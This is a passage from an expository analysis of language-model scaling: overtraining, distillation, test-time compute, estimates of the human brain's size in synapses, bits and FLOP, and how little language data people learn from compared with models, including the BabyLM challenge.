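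The researchers then fitted the law to five small runs, only one of them overtrained, and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens. That model took 300 times as much compute as the five runs combined. The prediction was within 0.7% of the measured loss. This is impressive for such a large extrapolation, though 0.7% of a loss of 2.0 is about half the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

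Gadre and colleagues also predicted the overtrained model's average error rate on 17 tasks to within 3.6%. Single tasks were much harder to predict. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model near the optimum, their predictions of the error rate on HellaSwag were off by 26% to 82%, depending on the training text. Equal loss is therefore better evidence of equal average ability than of equal ability on any one task.

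Sardana and colleagues found that loss and average task scores kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter for their smallest model and up to 1,000 for some of the larger ones. They saw no plateau and concluded that they had no evidence for a critical model size. Their result does not rule out a minimum size, because loss approaches its floor so gradually that even these runs would not show a plateau. With the corrected constants, raising a 150-million-parameter model from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per parameter should still lower its loss by 0.10, leaving 0.07 to gain from all further text.

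### Why developers pay for overtraining

How far overtraining pays off depends on how much people use the model. If it processes $D_{\text{inf}}$ tokens during its working life, its total compute is about

$$6ND + 2ND_{\text{inf}}.$$

Sardana and colleagues minimized this total while holding the loss fixed, using DeepMind's original constants. To match a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model over 2 trillion tokens of use, training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text reduces the total by 17%. To match a 30-billion-parameter model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much text, which reduces the total by 28%.

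Counting operations understates the saving in money, because computers are inefficient when they generate text one token at a time. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50% of their maximum speed in training but only 1% in generation. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model takes only 1.3% more operations than the alternative with the least total compute, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest alternative.

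This kind of demand arrived after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, developers had mostly chosen model sizes to minimize training compute until then. Afterward, the cost of running models led them to spend more on training without making models larger. Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 each include a 70-billion-parameter model, but the training text grew from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens.

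*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter. If the corrected constants apply to it, its loss equals that of a compute-optimal model with about 34 billion parameters, and it took 5.5 times as much compute to train. This reduction to about a quarter of the size is most of the reduction that extra text could achieve. The 70-billion-parameter version corresponds to a compute-optimal model with about 190 billion parameters. The blog Educating Silicon estimates 260 billion, but only because it looked up Llama's number of tokens per parameter in a column of total tokens.

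Test-time compute, the computation a model spends while answering, can lower the best model size much further. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same amount of compute for answering, so smaller models could make more attempts. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right 10% of the time would have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 attempts.

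For a fixed training budget, the best overtrained model beat the best model from the ordinary range of ratios on all eight tasks:

| Task | Best overtrained model | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
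| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

On the reasoning task, the better-scoring model is one twenty-fourth the size of the larger one, well below the limit of one seventh. That limit applies to models that reach the same loss, which the small model did not. It scored higher because it could make 27 attempts with the compute the large model used for one. The scoring also assumes that someone can recognize the correct attempt, which is easy for a program with tests but hard for many other tasks. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and some of the scores are close to zero, so these results are weak evidence about systems near human ability.

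### Drawbacks of heavy overtraining

Before releasing a model, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more initial training can make the fine-tuned model worse.

Researchers fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower than the other on a test of instruction following and about 2% lower on standard benchmarks. It performed about as well as a version trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

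The likely cause is that longer training makes a model's abilities more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Springer and colleagues trained much smaller models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise raised its loss. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of the extra training. Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage but can limit how much the model learns.

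This could also make overtrained models harder to compress. One common method stores each parameter with fewer digits, and the rounding errors act somewhat like noise. The noise experiment suggests that heavily trained models would lose more performance from these errors, but Springer and colleagues did not test compression directly.

The harm appeared in OLMo-1B at more than about 2,500 tokens per parameter. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no harm with up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so they may not have trained long enough to show it. Roberts and colleagues also found that fine-tuning somewhat lowered the best ratio of tokens to parameters, though it stayed far above 20. Overtraining therefore remains useful, but models with equal loss before fine-tuning may not have equal ability afterward.

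### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to every possible next token. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, a teacher might give 85% to "Canberra" and 10% to "Sydney". The 10% for "Sydney" gives the student information that the correct answer alone does not.

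Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this helps, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens. A teacher's size and training affected the student only through the teacher's own loss. Distillation beat ordinary training under two conditions:

- The student's training text or compute had to be below a threshold, which was higher for larger students.
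- The teacher had to exist already or have other uses. When the researchers counted the full cost of a teacher made for one student, ordinary training always won.

Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training catches up with distillation given enough text, even when the teacher's compute isn't counted, and that models of the same size reach the same loss under both methods in the limit of unlimited data. Distillation therefore doesn't lower the minimum size for a given loss, but it does reduce the compute needed to train a small model. This matters in practice because training a model close to the minimum size takes so much compute.

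Running the teacher can also take a lot of compute. Training a student with 1 billion parameters takes 6 billion FLOP per token, and a teacher with 10 billion parameters uses another 20 billion to produce its probabilities. With the same compute, the student could train on more than four times as much text without a teacher.

Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher past a certain point made the student worse, apparently because the student could no longer imitate it well. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the gap between teacher and student is not just a matter of size, because the best teacher also depends on how long the student trains.

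Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, found the same pattern when they trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens under 24 different teachers. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, one of the student's own size raised its scores on 15 benchmarks by an average of 4.3%, while one with 8 billion parameters raised them by only 2.8%. Even a teacher identical to the student except for its random starting point raised them by 1.5%.

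On the benchmarks, distillation at best helped about as much as doubling the model's size. An ordinary 3.8-billion-parameter model scored only slightly higher than the distilled student. On the training text, distillation closed only about a quarter of the gap between the two sizes. Lu and Liu likewise report that distillation improves performance on unfamiliar text and tasks more than the fit to the training text.

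Developers also use distillation after the main training, to pass on skills that a teacher model gained through reinforcement learning. In the on-policy version, the student writes its own answers and the teacher scores each token. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, tested this on mathematics problems, using every pairing of five models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. Teachers larger than the student added little, and the smallest students got worse under the largest teachers. The 0.5-billion-parameter student reached 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest student reached 87.3%.

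Each pairing had only one run, so small differences may be due to chance, but the gap between 40.8% and 87.3% is large. When teacher and student were the same size, the student did about as well as it would have if trained directly with reinforcement learning. In these experiments, distillation passed on a skill well, but it did not let a model perform like one 28 times its size.

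## Measurements of the brain's size in machine terms

Comparing a model's size with the brain's requires an estimate of the brain's size, and $10^{14}$ synapses is a round, very uncertain figure. Counts of nerve cells, samples of synapses and estimates of computation give sizes that differ by a factor of millions, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about what in the brain corresponds to a parameter.

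### Counting neurons

The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. It comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator. *Cellular scaling rules for the brain of Artiodactyla*, a study of hoofed mammals, describes the steps. Researchers break down a piece of brain until only the cell nuclei remain, floating in a known volume of liquid. They stir the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, stain the DNA and count the nuclei in small samples under a microscope. Multiplying the average density of nuclei by the total volume gives the number of cells. To find the share that are neurons, researchers use a second stain, which attaches to a protein in the nuclei of most neurons but not of other cells.

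Few human brains have gone through this process. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that the famous figure of 86 billion neurons rests on four men aged 50 to 71, whose counts ran from about 79 billion to 95 billion. With so few brains, the 95% confidence interval for the average is 73 billion to 99 billion. A second study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of 67 billion (95% confidence interval 61 billion to 73 billion). The women's brains were lighter, and scaling their average up in proportion to weight gives 79 billion. Among the five women, however, heavier brains did not have more neurons.

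Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the usual figure but recommends using such estimates cautiously. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, which used the older method of counting cells in sampled slices of tissue, reports roughly similar numbers for the cerebrum in four Danish brains. The two methods disagree about whales. Slice counts have given more cortical neurons than the human average, while the dissolving method predicts a few billion at most, according to Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*.

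An error of 20 or 30% hardly matters for a comparison with language models. The location of the neurons matters more. Only about 16 billion, or 19%, are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Most of the rest are in the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and is best known for coordinating movement. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, but Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 97.5% of them in the cerebellum. The total number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to intelligence.

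### Counting synapses

*Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimates the number of synapses in the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the cerebral cortex, from the brains of five young men. Synapses are too small and numerous to count one by one, so the researchers used an electron microscope to count those in randomly chosen samples from each of the neocortex's four main regions, then multiplied the density by the region's estimated volume. The average was 164 trillion synapses, with a standard deviation of 17%. The researchers also checked in five large animals whether synapses disappear while a body awaits preservation. A two-day delay lowered the density by 3.9%, which could have been due to chance.

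Other estimates for the cortex are of the same order of magnitude. The entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in BioNumbers, a database of biological measurements, gives about 150 trillion, based on 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each. Textbook figures range from 60 trillion to 240 trillion. The computer model in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* uses an assumed density of 660 million synapses per cubic millimeter. At that density, a cortex with about 500 cubic centimeters of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of its synapses, would have 330 trillion synapses, twice the 2001 count.

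The number of synapses in the rest of the brain is even less certain. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, by a group that researches the future of AI, found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated from the neocortex. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. The whole brain would have about 1.3 times as many synapses as the neocortex if synapses are distributed in proportion to volume, or 2.3 times as many if they are distributed in proportion to energy use. With 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the whole brain would have 180 trillion to 320 trillion.

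The higher figure, 700 trillion, looks like a mistake. It multiplies 100 billion neurons by 7,000 synapses, but AI Impacts traced the 7,000 to a source that described only the neocortex. Most of the brain's neurons are tiny cells in the cerebellum with a handful of synapses each. The top of the commonly quoted range, $10^{15}$, has the same problem, since it would require an average of 10,000 synapses for every neuron in the brain. The best estimate for an adult is probably 2 or 3 times $10^{14}$, a little above the round figure of $10^{14}$.

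### How much information a synapse holds

One synapse may not be equivalent to one parameter, because a computer can store a parameter far more precisely than the brain may be able to set a synapse's strength. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated the precision of synaptic strength from the shapes of synapses in the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories.

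Many synapses sit on spines, small bumps on the branches that receive a neuron's input. A bigger spine usually has a stronger synapse. Sometimes the same incoming fiber contacts two spines on the same branch, so both have received the same signals and shared the same cell's responses. If experience sets synaptic strength precisely, the two spines should be the same size.

Bartol and colleagues found 17 such pairs, 10 of them in a block of tissue about 6 micrometers across that they had fully reconstructed. The paired spines were nearly identical in volume, with a typical coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083, compared with 0.39 for spines on different branches fed by the same fiber.

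The largest spines had 60 times the volume of the smallest. The researchers calculated that this range holds 26 sizes, each about 17% larger than the one before, if an ideal observer must be able to tell neighboring sizes apart 69% of the time. Specifying one of 26 sizes takes $\log_2 26 = 4.7$ bits.

The differences within pairs include measurement error, so the brain's precision may be higher than this estimate implies. But the estimate may also be too high, because 26 sizes carry the full 4.7 bits only if all are equally common, and small spines are much more common than large ones. Seventeen pairs from one region of the rat brain are also a small sample from which to generalize to $10^{14}$ human synapses. Other estimates range from 0.25 to about 5 bits. Storage may also change with learning. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites later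 evidence that strengthening synapses in another part of the hippocampus increased their capacity.

A synapse is much less precise when it transmits a signal than its size suggests. An incoming pulse, called a spike, releases the signaling chemical only with some probability $p$. To estimate a synapse's average response with a coefficient of variation $c$, the receiving cell needs about

$$n = \frac{1-p}{p\,c^2}$$

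spikes. With $p = 0.2$ and $c = 0.083$, that is 581 spikes, or almost ten minutes at one spike per second. The brain can apparently set a synapse's strength precisely over minutes, but a single spike conveys little of that precision.

Barrett and van Rossum (2008), in *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, calculated that synapses with a few fixed strengths can store about as much as continuously variable ones, provided the number of synapses per neuron stays below a certain limit. That limit is comparable to the number found in real brains.

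The pattern of connections also holds information. *Hebbian Wiring Plasticity Generates Efficient Network Structures for Robust Inference* cites an estimate that about 6% of the possible connections between two groups of cells in the mouse hippocampus exist. If the wiring were otherwise random, knowing whether a given pair of cells is connected would provide 0.33 bits of information. Dividing this by the 6% of pairs that are connected gives 5.5 bits per synapse, slightly more than the synapse's strength holds. Real wiring depends on distance and cell type, so the true figure must be lower.

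At 4.7 bits per synapse, the strengths of 180 trillion to 320 trillion synapses alone hold about 105 to 190 terabytes. A network with $10^{14}$ parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 200 terabytes, though the parameters may carry much less learned information than that. Measured by storage, a synapse holds about 30% as many bits as a parameter.

### Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation

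The brain's speed gives another measure of its size. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP per second would be enough to perform any mental task a human brain can perform, given the right software. The report, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and considers four methods:

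- The mechanistic method adds up the operations needed to model the brain's signals in enough detail to reproduce its abilities.
- The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, then scales up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec put the work of the retina at $10^9$ calculations per second and the whole brain at $10^{14}$.
- The limit method starts from energy. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, so a brain running on 20 watts can perform at most about $2 \times 10^{22}$ irreversible operations per second.
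- The communication method compares the traffic between parts of the brain with the traffic inside computers. One such estimate is $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second, but Carlsmith did not check it closely.

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. The central calculation multiplies three numbers:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | $10^{14}$ | $10^{15}$ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
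| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second | $10^{13}$ | $10^{17}$ |

The low spike rate comes mainly from the brain's limited energy supply. One analysis found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second from every neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many older estimates assumed around 100 spikes per second, and so gave the brain far more computing power. One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike simply adds the synapse's strength to the voltage of the receiving cell. Allowing 100 FLOPs per spike covers complications such as the way each signal rises and fades. Carlsmith finds it plausible that learning fits into the same range and that the brain's other kinds of signaling would add comparatively little.

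Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough to match the human brain's abilities, and put the chance that more than $10^{21}$ is required at under 10%. These are estimates of how much computation is sufficient, and someone might build a system that needs less.

Neuroscience provides only weak support for any such number. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith's estimates also cover only the computation needed to run a system. Training one takes far more, and forecasts of training based on these figures have their own difficulties.

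A dense transformer needs 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it processes, so a model with $10^{14}$ parameters needs $2 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per token. At $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, it could process five tokens per second, a bit faster than ordinary speech. The synapse count and the central speed estimate are therefore consistent, but they don't confirm each other, because Carlsmith's calculation starts from the number of synapses.

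The low spike rate also makes the brain look more like a mixture-of-experts model than a dense one. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, only about 1 to 10% of synapses receive a spike in any tenth of a second. In a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses, that would be $10^{12}$ to $10^{13}$ active synapses.

### Whether one neuron needs a deep network

A neuron may do more than add up its inputs, in which case one parameter per synapse would be too few. Inputs arrive on dendrites, the neuron's branching extensions, where they can strengthen or weaken each other before reaching the cell body.

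Carlsmith discusses a 2020 preprint by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of one large cortical neuron by predicting its voltage and spikes from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. Accurate imitation required a seven-layer network, which had about 9 million parameters based on the layer sizes Carlsmith lists. The neuron had 1,278 synaptic inputs, so this is around 7,000 parameters per synapse. Running the network took about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per second. For 100 billion neurons, that would be $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second, two million times Carlsmith's central figure.

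A much smaller network may be able to do the same job. Beniaguev and colleagues thought so too, and released their data to help others look for one. Most of the difficulty came from a single type of receptor, NMDA, whose effect on the cell is slow and depends on voltage. When they removed its contribution from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Earlier researchers had also done well with simple models of other simulated neurons. In one case, a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a cell's responses, compared with 82% for a single layer.

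A neuron's shape also suggests a limit on the compute needed to model it. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that because dendrites form a tree, a neuron cannot have more branching points where signals interact than it has inputs. Carlsmith gives the example of a neuron with 1,000 inputs. Adding the inputs and applying one nonlinear step takes 1,010 FLOP, if the nonlinear step takes 10. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own nonlinear step, takes 1,120. Even one nonlinear step per input would raise the total only about elevenfold. The argument gives less reason to expect a low total if a computer must recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives.

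A more basic problem with counting the imitator's parameters is that a system can take a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane does, without being able to do what a supercomputer does. Most of the 9 million parameters presumably describe the electrical behavior of one type of cell, and billions of similar cells could share that description. Individual cells would differ mainly in the strengths of their synapses and a few other properties. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the brain stores thousands of learned numbers per synapse than that running a brain might take more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate.

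### Counting only the language areas

A language model doesn't need to balance a body, control breathing or recognize faces. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and vision takes up perhaps a quarter to a third of the human cortex. It might be fairer to compare a language model with only the parts of the brain that handle language.

Broca's area and Wernicke's area are regions of the cortex that are especially important for producing and understanding speech. An informal estimate gives them 400 million to 700 million neurons with 1,000 synapses each. Counting each synapse as one parameter gives 400 billion to 700 billion parameters. By that count, the largest language models of 2022 were already about the size of the brain's language system.

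The figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron is reasonable for the whole brain, where the cerebellum's tiny cells lower the average, but it is too low for the cortex. Dividing the 164 trillion synapses of the 2001 count by 16 billion cortical neurons gives about 10,000 per neuron. At that rate, the same 400 million to 700 million neurons have 4 trillion to 7 trillion synapses. Calculating by area gives a slightly higher number. The two language regions cover about 3 of the roughly 50 areas on a standard map of the cortex, or 6%, and 6% of 164 trillion is about 10 trillion. That is 57 times GPT-3's parameter count and 25 times Trinity Large's total parameter count.

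Even 10 trillion may be too low an estimate for the parts of the brain that do what a language model does. Answering a question about anatomy or planning a computer program takes knowledge and reasoning that depend on much of the cortex. The language areas also do work that a language model doesn't, such as helping to control the mouth and throat, so those parts can't be cleanly separated from the rest of the brain.

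### Whether the brain has capacity to spare

If much of the brain is redundant, a smaller network could match it even if each synapse is equivalent to one parameter. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect a whole cerebral hemisphere in young children with severe epilepsy. Many of these children go on to talk and attend school, although they usually have lasting weakness on one side of the body and often have learning difficulties. Crows and parrots, whose brains are no bigger than a walnut, solve problems that challenge monkeys, but their neurons are densely packed, so they have more of them than their brain size suggests.

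Healthy human brains also vary about twofold in size, and *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that the number of cortical neurons varied by 100% or more in each of three studies. If ability depended strongly on the number of neurons, these differences should have obvious effects. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, a paper on brain evolution, describes the evidence as equivocal. In humans, indirect measures of neuron number have a moderate relationship with cognitive performance, and the relationship differs between the sexes. Laboratory mice showed no such relationship.

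Scaling laws also predict a weak relationship between size and ability, however, so finding one is not good evidence of redundancy. In the corrected formula fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, halving a network's parameters raises the part of its loss due to limited size by only 27%. If brains behaved similarly, a person with half the usual number of synapses would do slightly worse, and other differences between people could easily hide the effect. A child who grows up with one hemisphere is comparable to a network trained at half the size rather than a finished network with half its parameters deleted.

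One parameter per synapse remains the most sensible rule for the whole brain, though it could be off by perhaps a factor of ten either way. The 2022 claim is interesting only if brain size is measured with a count of this kind, because GPT-3 already had twice as many parameters in 2020 as the brain has neurons.

| Assumption | Size of the brain in parameters |
|---|---|
| One parameter per neuron | $9 \times 10^{10}$ |
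| Language areas only, 1,000 synapses per neuron | 4 to 7 × $10^{11}$ |
| Language areas only, 6% of the synapses counted in the neocortex | $10^{13}$ |
| All synapses, with 4.7 bits each repacked into 16-bit parameters | 5 to 9 × $10^{13}$ |
| Round figure, one parameter per synapse | $10^{14}$ |
| Neocortex only, one parameter per synapse | 1.6 × $10^{14}$ |
| Whole brain, extrapolated from the neocortex by volume or energy use | 1.8 to 3.2 × $10^{14}$ |
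| Dense network processing five tokens per second at $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second | $10^{12}$ to $10^{16}$ |
| 10,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons | $10^{15}$ |
| 7,000 parameters per synapse, as in the seven-layer imitation of one neuron | 7 × $10^{17}$ |

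## Learning from as little data as a person gets

The brain may have about $10^{14}$ parameters, but comparing it with a large language model also requires knowing how much data each learns from. A person learns from tens of thousands of times fewer words than the model does, though people disagree about whether words are the right thing to count.

### Words heard and read by adulthood

By age five, children have heard about 50 million words and process grammar much as adults do, as Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon note in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026). At that rate, about 27,000 words a day, a person would hear 200 million words by age 20. Reading for an hour a day from age 8, at 250 words a minute, would add 66 million, and three hours a day would add about 200 million. A 20-year-old has therefore probably taken in between 200 million and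 400 million words.

*How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022) gives an upper bound on the amount of language a person takes in. It assumes 100,000 words a day for 50 years, which would mean listening for about 11 hours a day at an ordinary talking speed. At the post's rate of two tokens per word, the total is 3.65 billion tokens, although the post mistakenly gives 5.48 million.

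The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its 2025 model Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. The table uses 1.3 tokens per word, except for Nardo's figure.

| Learner | Tokens | Kimi K2's tokens as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Child of five | 65 million | 240,000 |
| Person of 20 | 260 million to 520 million | 30,000 to 60,000 |
| Person of 50, upper bound | 3.65 billion | 4,200 |

### Whether sights and sounds count as training data

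The gap disappears if everything a person sees, hears and touches counts as data. People who make this argument often assume that the senses deliver about a million bits per second. Someone awake for 16 hours a day would then have received about $4 \times 10^{14}$ bits by age 20. Kimi K2 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, so each token carries at most about 17 bits and the whole training text at most $2.7 \times 10^{14}$, which is less than the person received.

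The writer Gwern Branwen finds this unconvincing because most sensory input is predictable. Someone sitting at a computer sees nearly the same picture every second. Branwen (2024) points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* that image models need only a few hundred or a few thousand tokens to represent a picture, and that fairly small models learn images well.

If a person saw one new picture every waking second, and each picture were worth 250 tokens, sight would supply about 100 billion tokens by age 20. That is 200 to 400 times as many tokens as the person gets from words, but less than 1% of Kimi K2's training text. The real figure must be much lower, because each second's picture mostly repeats the last.

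People born blind miss most of this input, yet they usually learn to talk and reason normally. Branwen says, without citing studies, that blind and deaf people often have normal general reasoning ability. Deaf children who grow up with a sign language also develop well, while those with no language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting difficulties. This suggests that access to language matters more than the amount of sound a child hears. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language by touch from the age of six, and later earned a college degree. Her case limits how important sight and hearing can be, but it doesn't show that the senses contribute nothing, because she still had touch and had seen and heard normally before her illness.

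Children also choose some of their own data by exploring and asking questions. In theory, a learner who always picks the most informative example can cut its errors exponentially with the number of examples, far faster than scaling laws predict, which could explain the entire gap. But Branwen observes that children don't choose especially well. They will watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to act largely at random when they explore a new game.

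The comparison also changes if the learner already knows a lot. A trained language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, and researchers have had models translate an unfamiliar language after reading one grammar book. An adult learning a card game also draws on decades of experience. The gap of 30,000 or more between people and models applies to learning from scratch, and it is smaller and harder to measure when they learn something new afterward.

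### Whether evolution counts as earlier training

Hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn's brain, so comparing it with a network that starts with random parameters may be unfair. Nardo also gives an upper bound that accounts for evolution. Two million years at 100,000 words a day comes to 146 trillion tokens, more than nine times Kimi K2's training text.

This number comes from assuming that human ancestors talked all day for two million years and that evolution learns from every word, even though natural selection acts only on who survives and has children. Whatever evolution learns has to fit in the genome, which has about 3.1 billion letters, or less than 800 megabytes at 2 bits per letter. The strengths of the brain's synapses hold an estimated 105 to 190 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much, so the genome can't specify each one. Nearly all of that detail must come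 from experience or chance.

A small amount of inherited information can still be very useful. Foals walk within hours of birth, too soon to have learned by trial and error. The genome can set out the brain's general wiring, how synapses change, and what an infant pays attention to, such as faces and voices. This is more like a researcher's choice of network design and training method than like training on trillions of tokens. Good choices of that kind can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, so evolution probably accounts for part of a child's apparent efficiency.

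The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that children hear too little language to work out grammar from examples alone, and so must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Language models have no such built-in constraints, so training one on as many words as a child hears can test his argument.

### The BabyLM challenge

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. The organizers supply a collection of text for each track, though entrants may assemble their own. The larger collection, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), contains 29 million words of conversation with children, 26 million from children's books and 20 million from film subtitles. Most of the rest is simplified Wikipedia articles.

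The main test of grammar, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, as with "the keys to the door are lost" and "the keys to the door is lost". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

GPT-BERT, which learns by filling in hidden words as well as by predicting the next one, scored highest among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. A model with GPT-2's design, which only predicts the next word, scored 75% after 100 million words. The 20 people tested, who each judged only 335 pairs, scored about 90% individually and 96% when their judgments were combined.

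The best small models score nearly as well as people on this test, but they do much worse on the constructions in Chomsky's argument. To turn "the boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, English speakers move the second "is" to the front. The simpler rule of moving the first "is" gives "is the boy who smiling is happy?" Models trained on about 10 million words of conversation with children did not learn to prefer the correct rule. In another experiment, GPT-2 models scored barely above chance on forming questions, and did no better with 50 million words than with 10 million.

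Bazin and colleagues conclude that these models neither refute nor confirm Chomsky's argument. The failures show that one type of network, trained in one way, needs more data than a child. The cause could be missing innate constraints or an inefficient way of learning.

The models don't learn under a child's conditions, either. The 2025 challenge allowed ten passes through the text, so a model with 100 million words could process a billion in all. But the text doesn't show what a speaker is pointing at, which a child can see. Making the text more like what children hear has had no consistent effect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored the same on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia.

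Several entrants tried to imitate other parts of childhood:

- **Ordering the text from simple to complex** was the most popular approach in 2025, as in earlier years, but changes to the network's design or its training objective worked better.
- **Adding pictures** hasn't helped much so far. No entry in 2024 beat the organizers' own models that learned from both images and text.
- **Feedback from a larger model**, which could correct the learner's sentences, did produce some good models. Scores were still generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word track.

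These results are only weak evidence against the idea that sight and conversation explain the gap, because the methods are new and the models are small. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the fourth challenge, which adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

Grammar scores also understate what a model gains from more text. In 2023, the best BabyLM entries outscored leading large language models on tests of grammar and language understanding, but the large models are clearly more capable in use. For example, the small models lack the ability to learn a task from examples in their input. Charpentier and colleagues had hoped to use this ability in their tests but found that it did not develop reliably. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens, while ten passes through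 100 million words is about 1.3 billion tokens.

### Larger networks when text is scarce

BabyLM entrants mostly use small models, on the usual assumption that a large network will memorize a small amount of text and then predict new text badly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, researchers at Stanford University tested this assumption with no limit on compute and 200 million tokens of web text, somewhat less than a 20-year-old has taken in.

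With ordinary settings, the assumption was right. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each was trained for its best number of passes over the data. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, so a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. This makes it harder for the model to memorize odd details of the text. The usual setting is 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2, about 30 times as strong.

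Once the researchers tuned weight decay for each size, larger models were always better. Their biggest had 1.4 billion parameters for 200 million tokens, or 7 parameters per token. The ratio that is best when text is plentiful is one parameter for every 20 tokens, so this model was 140 times too large by that standard. The loss followed the formula

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions.

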